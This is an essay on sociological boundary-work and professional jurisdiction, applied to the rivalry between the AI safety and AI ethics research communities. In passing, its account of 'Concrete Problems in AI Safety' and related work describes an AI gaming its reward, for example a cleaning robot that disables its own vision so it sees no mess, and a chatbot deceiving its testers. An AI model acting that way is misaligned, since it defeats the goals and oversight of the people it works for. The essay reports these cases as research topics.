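# Boundary-work between AI safety and AI ethics: rival claims to expertise over AI governance

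## What is boundary-work?

Boundary-work means describing science, or one's own field, in a way that excludes rivals. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) introduced the term in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* to explain how scientists win and keep authority and money. The idea bears on artificial intelligence (AI) because two communities, AI safety and AI ethics, both offer governments expert advice about the technology, and members of each have publicly argued that the other has the wrong kind of expertise. Broadly, AI safety researchers study how advanced systems could escape human control or cause catastrophes, while AI ethics researchers study unfairness and other harms in systems that people already use.

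Gieryn started by observing that people separate science from non-science in practice without an agreed definition of science. School administrators put chemistry on the curriculum but not alchemy, the US National Science Foundation funded some physicists but no psychics, and journal editors rejected manuscripts as unscientific. Philosophers and sociologists had tried for more than a century to state what distinguishes science from other ways of seeking knowledge, and by the early 1980s many of them thought the effort had failed.

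### The demarcation problem

The demarcation problem is the philosophical question of what, if anything, separates science from non-science. Karl Popper gave the best-known answer, that a statement is scientific only if some conceivable observation could contradict it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008, revised 2025) sets out the standard objections that this criterion excludes some legitimate science and admits some pseudoscience. For example, Popper considered astrology a pseudoscience, but it meets his criterion because researchers have tested and refuted it.

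Later proposals also ran into trouble. Thomas Kuhn thought puzzle-solving was the mark of science, since an astronomer whose prediction failed had a new problem to work on, while an astrologer could do nothing constructive with a failure. Popper replied that astrologers solve puzzles too. Imre Lakatos wanted to judge whole research programmes over time, by whether each new theory makes surprising predictions that come true. The sociologist Robert Merton looked to the scientific community's norms, such as judging a claim without regard to who made it and exposing cherished beliefs to scrutiny. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem*, most specialists now agree that Popper's criterion fails, and "science" can be defined only by family resemblance, a set of overlapping likenesses with no single shared trait.

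In the same year as Gieryn's article, the philosopher Larry Laudan called the question uninteresting and probably intractable, and advised everyone to stop using words such as "pseudoscience". Massimo Pigliucci and other philosophers disagree. The distinction has practical uses, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because courts have to weigh expert testimony and patients have to tell medicine from quackery. Its entry also reports much more agreement about particular cases than about the criteria for judging them.

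A biologist who calls creationism unscientific can count on nearly every colleague to agree, whatever test each of them has in mind. But a critic who says the same of a young field that makes claims about future technology has to choose a test, and the choice may settle the verdict. A forecast that no present observation could contradict does badly by Popper's standard. Lakatos's standard can't be applied until the field's predictions have had time to succeed or fail. Judging the field by Merton's norms means looking at how its researchers treat their critics. Another proposal, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would place a doctrine outside science if it conflicts with the most reliable knowledge available on its subject, which leaves the decision to specialists in that subject. This rule is sensible for homeopathy, but where two groups each claim to be the specialists, somebody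 must decide between them before it can be applied.

### Gieryn's definition and his three occasions

Gieryn studied how scientists themselves separate science from non-science, rather than taking up the philosophers' question. He defined boundary-work as scientists' attribution of selected characteristics to science in order to build a social boundary that marks some other intellectual activity as non-science. The characteristics may concern scientists themselves, their methods, their stock of knowledge, their values or the way they organise their work. Speakers select the traits that make science look good beside a particular rival. Their audience is usually the public and its politicians, who control scientists' funding, teaching posts and freedom to continue their work.

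Gieryn expected to find boundary-work on three occasions, and he had a historical case for each. When members of a profession want to expand into territory that another profession claims, they heighten the contrast between the two. When they want a monopoly over authority and resources, they expel rivals within the profession by calling them "pseudo", "deviant" or "amateur". And when they want to protect their autonomy, they deny responsibility for the harmful consequences of their work and blame outsiders.

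### Tyndall, the phrenologists and the National Academy

John Tyndall (1820–1893) followed Michael Faraday at the Royal Institution in London, where he lectured to lay and scientific audiences on the progress of science. British scientists then had few career opportunities and poor facilities, and both the churches and the engineers stood in the way of improvement. The churches held power over education and claimed some authority over natural events. During the cattle plague of 1865, the cholera of 1866 and the Prince of Wales's typhoid in 1871, the clergy led public prayers for relief, and when the prince recovered they credited the prayers. Tyndall encouraged a proposal to test whether prayer worked by directing the nation's prayers at one hospital and comparing its death rates before and after. The proposal caused a furious debate, but nobody ran the experiment. The engineers were an obstacle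 because many Victorians believed that self-taught practical men had built the steam engine and the telegraph without help from science, and so saw little reason to spend public money on scientists.

Tyndall presented science as useful, empirical, sceptical and objective when he contrasted it with religion. He argued that scientists checked their theories against observation while theologians resented any attempt at verification, and that science improved the country's material condition while religion supplied comfort and poetry. When he contrasted scientists with mechanics, he instead presented science as a search for the unseen causes behind the facts. He told a Glasgow audience in 1876 that brewers had learned by long experience how to make good beer but not why the method worked, so they could not explain why a batch went sour. He also argued that scientists wanted knowledge while mechanics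 wanted profit, and that demanding practical results from scientists was like asking about the practical value of the *Iliad*.

So Tyndall called science empirical and useful when contrasting it with one rival, and theoretical and pure when contrasting it with the other. Gieryn gives two reasons for the second description. William Gladstone, prime minister for much of the period, often argued that industrialists could pay for research if it led to industrial profits, which made usefulness a weak argument for government grants. Oxford and Cambridge, where the country's elite studied, may also have found science more attractive as a mental discipline than as a way to make money.

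Tyndall advised the Board of Trade on lighthouse illumination from 1866, but he lost the argument to the Board's engineers and resigned in protest in 1882. Scientists prospered in the longer run, and by 1914 British public money for civil research had reached £2 million, or 3.6 per cent of all civil spending. Gieryn suggests that Tyndall's rhetoric helped. But his evidence is that the gains came after the speeches, and he makes no comparison that could separate the effect of the speeches from that of other changes in those decades.

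The second case is the expulsion of phrenology from science. Phrenologists held that the brain has a separate organ for each mental faculty, that the size of an organ shows the strength of its faculty, and that a practised examiner can read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. Their most vocal advocate in Edinburgh, George Combe, passed for a legitimate scientist until at least 1820. The city's anatomists wanted to exclude him, and the dispute soon became about what science is.

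Combe and the anatomists each considered their own position the more scientific. Combe thought that phrenology could answer religious and political questions, while the anatomists held that such ambitions spoiled a man's judgement of the evidence. They also disagreed about testing. Combe maintained that the cerebellum governs sexual activity and is larger in men than in women. When the philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments and found the opposite, Combe defended phrenology as an "estimative" science that dealt in approximate quantities, which phrenologists judged by touch. The two sides disagreed, too, about who should judge phrenology. Hamilton challenged Combe to name one practical anatomist who would stake his reputation on it. Combe answered that most of the experts had declared their contempt for it in advance, and he told his audiences to observe nature for themselves.

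The anatomists won. Combe failed to obtain the chair of Logic at Edinburgh University, the British Association for the Advancement of Science did not let him form a phrenological section, and the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely discussed the subject. Later researchers brought some phrenological ideas into physiological psychology but still excluded the phrenologists. Gieryn points out that the anatomists had much at stake, because the university assigned the structure of the body to them and the workings of the mind to the moral philosophers, and Combe's followers claimed both. But the anatomists were also right about the skull, and Hamilton had done an experiment to support his side. A critic can do boundary-work and make a sound criticism at the same time, so identifying the boundary-work does not settle whether the criticism is true.

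Gieryn took the third case from his own time. Officials in the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was using American science to strengthen its military, and they had begun to restrict what scientists could present in public. In August 1982 the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optics meeting in San Diego. The next month, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences issued a report that distinguished the basic research of universities, which seeks knowledge for its own sake, from the technology that firms and agencies develop from it. The panel argued that the Soviet military had gained very little from open scientific communication and far more from equipment purchases, espionage and illegal trade. It concluded that the government should leave the overwhelming majority of scientific communication unrestricted.

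Elsewhere in the same report, the panel reminded legislators that American technological leadership rests on university science, and that federal funding for it had levelled off about fifteen years earlier. The panel drew a sharp line between basic and applied research when it wanted to keep the government out, but blurred that line when it wanted government funding. Gieryn grants that the two positions are compatible, since basic knowledge can become applied knowledge over time. He could not say whether the argument had worked. By February 1983, the administration had started a high-level review of how to control the publication of sensitive papers.

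### Strains and interests

Sociologists had two kinds of theory that bore on whether these people believed what they said. Strain theories, in the tradition of Talcott Parsons, treat an ideology as a way of coping with conflicting demands in a social role. Interest theories, which go back to Karl Marx and Karl Mannheim, treat it as a weapon in the struggle for advantage. Gieryn used both, each for a different purpose.

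Strains are real tensions within science. Scientists should be original, which means racing to announce discoveries first, but they should also be humble and not fight over who was first. Scientific knowledge is both theoretical and empirical, and both pure and applied. Anyone may check it in principle, but only experts can in practice. Because both halves of each pair are true, scientists can honestly describe their work in more than one way. Their interests guide which description they choose for a particular audience at a particular time.

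Gieryn therefore thought that nobody could accuse Tyndall, the anatomists or the Academy's panel of bad faith. Tyndall exploited an ambivalence that already existed. Gieryn argued that treating such talk as a fiction in the service of professional advantage would mean assuming that the public was very gullible and scientists were thoroughly cynical. But he also denied that the strains explained everything, because scientists do compete for authority, power and resources.

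The separate roles the theory gives to strains and interests are its most useful part for later disputes, but they also make it hard to test. Any description of a field will suit somebody's interest, so an observer who looks for one afterwards will usually find it. The cases are most persuasive when the same speaker changes the description to suit a different rival or purpose, as Tyndall and the panel did. A group that describes itself the same way to every audience, including those that dislike the description, provides much weaker evidence for the theory.

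Gieryn expected the same style of rhetoric within science, between disciplines, specialties and theoretical schools, and he noted that other sociologists had already found it among artists and physicians. In *Cultural Boundaries of Science* (1999), he recast boundary-work as a credibility contest, in which rivals compete for the authority to say what is true about some part of the world. Lamont and Molnar (2002), surveying how social scientists use the idea of boundaries, summarise the book's three genres of contest as expulsion, expansion and protection of autonomy. These are the same three occasions for boundary-work that Gieryn gave in 1983, except that "expulsion" replaces "monopolisation". In the book, he also examines the late-1940s debate over whether the new National Science Foundation should be responsible for the social sciences, which concerned public funding as well as the boundary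 of science.

Other researchers applied the concept to government. In a 2001 passage that Hudson's *Boundary work* reproduces, David Guston cites Sheila Jasanoff's 1990 work on scientists who advise regulatory agencies. In that setting, the contested line is between the scientific and political parts of a decision. Guston reports that policy-making can go better when the line is blurred than when everyone tries to keep the two parts apart, contrary to what many advisers recommend.

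### Jurisdiction

Boundary-work describes how people argue for authority. The sociologist Andrew Abbott's term for what they hope to obtain is jurisdiction, an occupation's recognised claim to control a kind of work (*The System of Professions*, 1988). Doctors have jurisdiction over most prescribing, and lawyers over pleading in court. Abbott's central idea is that professions form a system in which they compete for a limited supply of work. One group's gain is therefore often another's loss, and a new technology or social problem can disrupt the system. His earlier article, *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986), calls competition between professions the determining fact in their history.

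A claim to jurisdiction usually rests on abstract knowledge. An occupation has to persuade others that its knowledge allows it to "classify a problem, reason about it, and take action on it" (Abbott, quoted in *Muscling in and Making Space*, a study of surgical care for older people). Professions press these claims in three arenas. They seek statutes and licences in the legal arena, and general acceptance that the work is properly theirs in the arena of public opinion. In the workplace, people settle from day to day who does what.

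A profession can win a claim to work in one arena without changing what happens in another. From the late 1930s, the American Bar Association negotiated national agreements with rival occupations over who could do legal work, including those with real estate agents in 1942 and accountants in 1944. Abbott judges in *Jurisdictional Conflicts* that these agreements dealt largely with legal and public jurisdiction and had little to do with what happened in offices.

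Full control is scarce, and most contests end in some compromise. Abbott distinguishes five, which Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues (2011), in *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries*, set out as follows:

- Subordination: the established profession keeps control, and the newcomers work under it.
- Intellectual jurisdiction: the established profession controls the knowledge of an area but lets others practise in it.
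- Division of labour: each side takes a part of the task, and the parts depend on each other but have equal standing.
- Advisory jurisdiction: one profession may interpret, moderate or partly modify what another does within its own territory. Abbott considers this the weakest form of control.
- Client differentiation: different groups of practitioners serve different groups of clients.

Kroezen and colleagues used 124 publications to apply the scheme to a contest between doctors and nurses. Where nurses may diagnose and prescribe fairly freely, the two professions share full jurisdiction, which is very rare in any field. Where a doctor diagnoses and a nurse then prescribes in consultation with the doctor, they divide the labour. In a third arrangement, a team of doctors, pharmacists and nurses writes a protocol for a particular condition and a nurse supplies the medicine under it, so the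 team holds the intellectual jurisdiction. Seven countries had introduced nurse prescribing by 2011, and in most of them control remained mainly with doctors. Kroezen and colleagues also noticed that nurses seemed to gain wider rights where concern about efficiency drove the push for change. If that is right, the needs of the health service shaped the settlement alongside any argument about who knew more about medicines.

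Gieryn and Abbott explain the cause of a contest differently. According to Lamont and Molnar, Abbott emphasises the objective character of the tasks over which professions compete, while Gieryn stresses how freely, and often arbitrarily, people can interpret the boundaries of science. The difference is one of degree, because Abbott also gives tasks a subjective side. *An ideal-typical model for comparing interprofessional relations and skill mix*, which applies Abbott's framework to health care, describes a task's objective qualities as technological or organisational and its subjective qualities as those that a culture assigns to a particular group. The subjective qualities are more open to challenge than the objective ones.

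In practice, too, jurisdiction does not always depend on boundary-work. Tyndall did a great deal of boundary-work against the engineers but never gained jurisdiction over lighthouses. English lawyers lost work to arbitrators in the late nineteenth century because merchants in the City of London grew tired of the delay and expense of the High Court, and in *Jurisdictional Conflicts* Abbott reports little sign that the lawyers fought back. Evidence that one group disparages another is therefore weak evidence about who controls the work. To establish that, one has to look at laws, appointments, budgets and daily practice.

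A 2019 review of Abbott's book, also titled *The system of professions*, concludes that his theory can indicate where professions will clash but not which will win, because it contains many variables and no rule for weighing them. The theory also fits AI research only by analogy, because nobody needs a licence to call themselves an AI safety researcher or an AI ethicist, and neither group can take the other to court for unqualified practice.

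### The two camps

AI safety is the research community that centres on alignment, loss of control and catastrophic risk. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals or values that its developers or users intend. The gravest danger that concerns this community is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI ethics is the research community that centres on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of deployed systems. People in both communities still dispute how much "safety" should cover. Many researchers belong to neither community, such as an engineer who works on making models faster and has never taken a side. Others belong to both, and may spend one month measuring whether a hiring tool disadvantages women and the next measuring whether a chatbot deceives its testers, with much the same methods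 and for the same employer.

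## How did AI safety and AI ethics come to be separate fields?

The founders of AI safety at first called their subject ethics. In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (2006), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote about superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than people at intellectual work. He thought the moral questions it raised were "quite distinct" from those of existing automation, but he called both ethics. A few years later he wrote about both in a single chapter with Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

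*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky 2011), a draft for a Cambridge handbook, begins with a bank that uses a machine learning algorithm to assess mortgage applications. The bank has hidden the applicants' race from the algorithm, yet its approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. In a test with ten equally qualified applicants, the algorithm accepts the white ones and rejects the black ones. An auditor might discover that it relies on addresses and so penalises people from poor districts. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that algorithms that take over social functions should be transparent, predictable and open to audit, and that somebody should be answerable for their mistakes.

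The chapter then turns to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that is competent across many domains. Bostrom and Yudkowsky consider its safety a different class of problem. The maker of a toaster can foresee what will happen inside it, but the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its moves, only that the moves would tend to win. Engineers of an AGI would have the same difficulty with everything it did, so they would have to check what the system was trying to do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call this work "the discipline of AI ethics". A reader on the forum LessWrong, in the thread *LINK*, noticed that the draft never used the word "friendly", Yudkowsky's label for AI with goals that are good for people. So in 2011 one chapter treated present discrimination and future AGI as separate problems but called both AI ethics.

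### "A wrong approach"

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wanted a different name and a different kind of expert. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (Yampolskiy, 2013) has the subtitle "Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach". Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that make moral decisions. Yampolskiy called such attempts "misguided", along with proposals to give machines rights, and asked instead for "a new science of safety engineering" to develop systems that could prove they were safe even while they improved themselves. The University of Louisville's *Q&A* (2024) credits him with coining the term "AI safety" in a 2011 publication.

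Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) gave a longer version of the argument in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*. They complained that most papers on machine ethics did "little more than argue" over which school of ethics to put into a machine, such as Kantian, utilitarian or Jewish ethics. They thought a system more intelligent than people could get around any fixed rule, and that punishment would not restrain a system more powerful than the state. They concluded that engineers would have to give such a system stable goals that reflected the whole range of human values.

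They also described who would do this work. One proposal was to keep a powerful AI in sealed hardware and ask it only questions with fixed possible answers, such as which of two cancer treatments to test first. A panel of "trained AI safety engineers" would approve each question beforehand. This was boundary-work on behalf of a profession that hardly existed yet, and the contrast between philosophers who argue and engineers who prove things resembles Tyndall's contrast between theologians and scientists. But Yampolskiy was attacking machine ethics, not research on discrimination by lenders, employers or courts, which makes up much of AI ethics today.

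Machine ethicists also distinguished ethics from safety. According to the overview *Machine Ethics*, work in that field has advanced the idea that robots should be "more than just safe". It quotes Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who argued that a machine acting on its own in an open environment must satisfy norms beyond ordinary product safety.

Few people worked strictly within one field. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) used the label "machine ethics", which Yampolskiy had rejected, for a project much like his. They wanted a machine ethics fit for an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which an AI repeatedly improves itself. In February 2016 Yampolskiy presented a classification of the ways AI could become dangerous at a workshop on "AI, Ethics and Society". A year later he and eight co-authors published *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*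 (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), which places machine ethics at the intersection of ethics and engineering.

### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

In June 2016 researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley put the name "AI safety" on a list of problems that ordinary machine learning researchers could work on. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, took accidents as their subject, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from the poor design of an AI system. Their main example is a robot that cleans an office, and they sort its possible accidents by where the design went wrong:

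- The designer chose the wrong objective. A robot with no goal except moving a box may knock over a vase on the way (a negative side effect). If its goal is to see no mess, it may disable its own vision (reward hacking).
- The designer knows the right objective but can't afford to check it often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask somebody about every object it finds (scalable oversight).
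- The objective is right, but the learning goes wrong. The robot may experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (a failure of safe exploration), or use in an office the harsh methods it learned in a factory (distributional shift).

Amodei and colleagues separated accidents from superintelligence in their introduction. Most public discussion had concerned extreme scenarios, which they thought could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". In a later section they grouped MIRI and Bostrom's Oxford institute as a "Futurist Community", which had worked at a more philosophical level and paid little attention to modern machine learning. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), which announced their paper on Google's research blog, described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative".

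In August 2016, Dario Amodei told the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks from technology, that he had found Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking, but noted that they came from outside machine learning (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*). He saw room for "a middle space" between their visions of the far future and the scattered technical literature on particular failures.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" differed from the futurists' work mainly in method. It describes reward hacking as a generalisation of wireheading, in which a system interferes with its own reward signal, and acknowledges that MIRI had already studied wireheading. Amodei and colleagues also expected their five problems to become more important as AI grew more capable. The Future of Life Institute had funded Paul Christiano, one of the paper's six authors. Machine learning researchers who found superintelligence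 embarrassing could now study closely related problems through experiments without mentioning it.

The paper's treatment of fairness is less consistent. In the introduction, Amodei and colleagues "strongly support" work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, and then call accidents "another class of problem". Near the end they list fairness, privacy and transparency under the heading "Related Problems in Safety", which makes fairness a safety problem, though not one of the accidents the paper is about.

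"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. That includes some fairness problems, such as a bank's algorithm rejecting black applicants when nobody intended it to. Amodei, who co-wrote the paper, told Conn that a similar case was one of the things that had drawn him to safety. Google's photo software had labelled pictures of black people as gorillas, which he attributed to a combination of the classifier and its training data.

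### Crawford's distraction argument

In the same week that *Concrete Problems* came out, Kate Crawford used the same incident to draw a different boundary. Crawford was a principal researcher at Microsoft and had co-chaired a White House symposium on AI and society. In *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, an essay for the *New York Times*, Crawford (2016) called Bostrom's and Elon Musk's warnings about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". She included the gorilla labels among her examples of discrimination that developers were building into their systems. She ended by observing that the loudest voices in the superintelligence debate were "affluent white men", while for people who already faced bias "the threats are here".

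Crawford drew the boundary partly by describing the people on the other side and partly by citing evidence. Her remark about affluent white men concerns who the speakers are and why they might worry about one danger more than another, not whether the danger is real. Her examples of discrimination, however, can be checked by anyone. In 2011 Bostrom and Yudkowsky had to invent a biased bank as their example, but by 2016 Crawford could cite products on sale.

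In October, Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo published *There is a blind spot in AI research* in *Nature*. They argued that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already used in hospitals and courtrooms, and that there were no agreed methods for assessing the lasting effects of these systems on people. The two had helped to organise four White House workshops on AI that summer. Conn, who watched all four, recalled researchers insisting that talks should cover only short-term issues, and then discussing control, transparency and bias, which she thought mattered for advanced systems as well.

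Crawford and Calo wanted researchers from a range of disciplines to carry out what they called a social-systems analysis. Boing Boing's *AI's blind spot* (2016) reproduces one of their examples. A machine learning system that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia worked well in most situations, but it advised doctors to send home patients with asthma, who are at high risk. The system had learned from the records of people who had needed further care, in which asthma patients rarely appeared because the hospital had always sent them straight to intensive care.

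*Concrete Problems* would class this failure as a result of learning from poorly chosen data, which a machine learning engineer should fix. Crawford and Calo would also examine the hospital guidelines and insurance policies that had shaped the records. The two groups could therefore agree that the system had failed but disagree about how to investigate it, and the choice of method would also determine which specialists get the work.

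### Separate conferences

Researchers on fairness had begun to organise before the essays of 2016. In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) trace their field to data-mining researchers who noticed bias in data-driven systems during the 2000s. The field gained attention from legal scholars, who argued that biased systems might break anti-discrimination law, and from the news organisation ProPublica, which investigated racial inequalities in software for pretrial decisions. The researchers gathered at a series of workshops on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML).

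Crawford's publication list includes a paper from the 2016 workshop, written with four colleagues, about the ethics of AI systems that experiment autonomously. Amodei and colleagues called a closely related problem safe exploration, so the two communities were working on some of the same questions in the same year.

The workshops grew into the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, now known as FAccT. Andrus and colleagues date it to 2017, though it first met in February 2018, in New York. That month, two of the main professional bodies in computing also held the first Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) in New Orleans. AIES covered a broader subject than FAccT and had the same title as the workshops where Yampolskiy had spoken two years earlier.

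Andrus and colleagues found that AI safety still had no independent conference in 2021. Its researchers met in workshops at the large machine learning conferences and at talks in laboratories such as OpenAI, and the field had attracted interest from philanthropists concerned with long-term risks to humanity. Safety researchers borrowed from economics and game theory to work out how a machine could infer what people want. Fairness researchers were more willing to take a sociotechnical view, which treats an AI system together with the people and institutions around it, and some of them concluded that certain systems, such as facial recognition for the police, should not exist. A conference also gives a field its own reviewers and publications that universities will count. After 2018 a young researcher could build a career in either fairness or AI safety without having to persuade anybody in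 the other field.

### The public break

By 2022 even a newcomer could see the hostility between the two fields. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had spent five months on leave at OpenAI when he gave a lecture to a student group in Texas, which he posted that November as *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. Aaronson (2022) told the students that "AI ethics and AI alignment are two communities that despise each other", and compared them to the rival liberation fronts in Monty Python's *Life of Brian*. Acknowledging that he was radically oversimplifying, he said the ethics side worried about racist systems and greedy companies, while the alignment side worried that a superintelligent machine would kill everyone. He thought politics made the hostility worse, because the ethics side was almost entirely on the left and the alignment side was often centrist or libertarian.

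Aaronson used "AI safety" for the whole range of worries about AI and wanted one scientific field to cover them. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) later retold Aaronson's remark about two communities that despised each other, but it called them AI ethics and AI safety, so the broad term had become the name of one community.

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter combined the concerns of both communities. It asked whether people should let machines flood the world with propaganda and automate away jobs, and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. Its first reference was to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a FAccT paper in which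 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell criticised large language models for their environmental harm, the prejudices they absorb from the web, and how easily readers mistake their fluent text for understanding.

Those four authors replied publicly within days. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media, but rejected the reasons for them. They argued that AI's harms come from the people and companies that deploy it and are already happening, as companies exploit workers, take data without permission and concentrate power in a few hands. They accused the letter's backers of hype and of longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority, and called longtermism dangerous. The Future of Life Institute had treated their paper as part of a common case for caution, and they rejected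 that use of it.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for governments and others to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had set extreme scenarios aside seven years earlier as unhelpful to research. The division that *Concrete Problems* had drawn between machine learning researchers and futurists had largely disappeared, and both groups were now much more clearly separate from AI ethics. Unlike the pause letter, the statement did not mention misinformation or jobs. An article on the site Flux complained that eminent technologists were now repeating many of the risks Gebru had described,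 but that her work was scarcely cited.

Häggström reports that the two letters were followed by a surge of complaints that talk of extinction was taking attention away from present harms. He had expected each side to tell the other to be quiet, but found that such demands came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He bases this on his own reading of the literature, and he places most of his own work on the safety side.

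### Was there ever one field?

Journalists began to describe the quarrel as a schism. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected in her July 2023 essay *Talking about a "schism" is ahistorical*. She argued that the people who study the harms of automated systems and the people who fear an all-powerful AI had never belonged to a single movement that could split.

The record mostly supports her. Research on fairness came out of data mining, law and the social sciences, while AI safety came out of philosophy and futurism before machine learning researchers took it up. But "ahistorical" is a little too strong. Bostrom and Yudkowsky discussed a racist algorithm under the name of AI ethics, Amodei and colleagues listed fairness as a related problem in safety, and Yampolskiy presented his work at an ethics workshop. The two communities used some of the same names for their work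 and sometimes attended the same events, but they never had a common research programme.

Denying that AI safety and AI ethics were ever one field is also a claim about boundaries, because it affects who counts as an expert. Bender's history can be right and still help her side in this way. If the two are halves of one field, a legislator who has heard from one ought to hear from the other, and both can speak as specialists in the risks of AI. If they were always separate, AI safety can't rely on the standing that fairness researchers earned by documenting harms in real systems, and has to establish its own. The word "schism" favours AI safety, since it gives the newer arrival in public debate an equal claim to a shared tradition.

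### Attempts to join them

Some researchers tried to bring the two fields together before they split publicly. Häggström credits Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh with stressing in 2019 how much the fields, then usually distinguished as "near-term" and "long-term", had in common. Häggström proposes dropping those terms because many experts had shortened their forecasts of when AI might rival human control from decades to a few years. If the forecasts are right, the two communities can no longer divide their work into near-term and long-term problems.

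Different communities can also work together around the idea of safety while each interprets it in its own way. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) calls safety a "boundary object" for this reason. For example, a 2022 White House blueprint put discrimination and bias under the heading of safe systems, whereas a 2024 California bill used "safe" mainly to mean that a model would not cause mass casualties or great financial damage. The drawback of such cooperation is that a model can meet one definition of safety but not the other.

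The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) includes both safety and ethics in its name. Its president is Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, so its leadership has closer ties to safety than to ethics. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025 and its second there a year later.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, addressed their proposals to this association. They want shared research programmes and venues, starting where the two agendas already overlap. Ethics researchers ask companies to explain automated decisions to the people affected, while safety researchers try to find out what happens inside a model, and both are trying to deal with systems that nobody can see into. Roytburg and Miller also count broad support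 for the 2023 call for a pause as common ground, which is hard to reconcile with the *Stochastic Parrots* reply. In their data, more than four-fifths of collaborations stayed within one community. As of 2026, IASEAI offers the two communities a place to meet, but it has not merged them, and FAccT and AIES remain separate conferences.

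## Why do AI ethics researchers say AI safety lacks scientific standing?

Critics of AI safety say that its predictions are speculative, its central idea is too vague to test, its priorities come from an ideology, and its members mostly check one another's work. Each complaint assumes a different standard of good science, so answering one may not answer another. Some of the critics work in AI ethics, others study internet policy or the assessment of new technologies, and a few want to reform AI safety from within.

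### Speculative

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a detailed case against the field's numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in the newsletter they now call AI as Normal Technology. Many people in AI safety estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and a government that believed an estimate of 10 per cent over a few decades would have good reason to restrict the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no such estimate has a basis that could justify the restriction. They know of three ways in which a forecaster might persuade a sceptic:

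- Induction from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers, known as a reference class. Extinction by AI has no reference class. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.
- Deduction from a theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and can calculate how much dust would darken the skies. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on governance, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.
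- Personal judgement, backed by a good record of forecasting other things.

Expert estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and forecasting experts spent months trying to persuade each other about existential risks, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median forecasting expert at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12 per cent, while a quarter of the forecasting experts gave figures too close to zero to see on the published graph.

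Past accuracy can't show which forecasters to trust on very unlikely events, and Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to explain why. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. That forecaster overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand, yet the error barely changes their average score. If the minimum forecast is ε, the two disagree on only about a fraction ε of events, and then only slightly. Their average scores differ by roughly ε² under the logarithmic score, which depends on the probability given to what actually happened, and by roughly ε³ under the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome. Chance variation in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so telling the two apart takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts under the logarithmic score and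 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score. With a minimum of 1 per cent, that is a hundred million forecasts and a trillion forecasts, respectively.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also discourages forecasters from giving very low probabilities, because the penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens is infinite.

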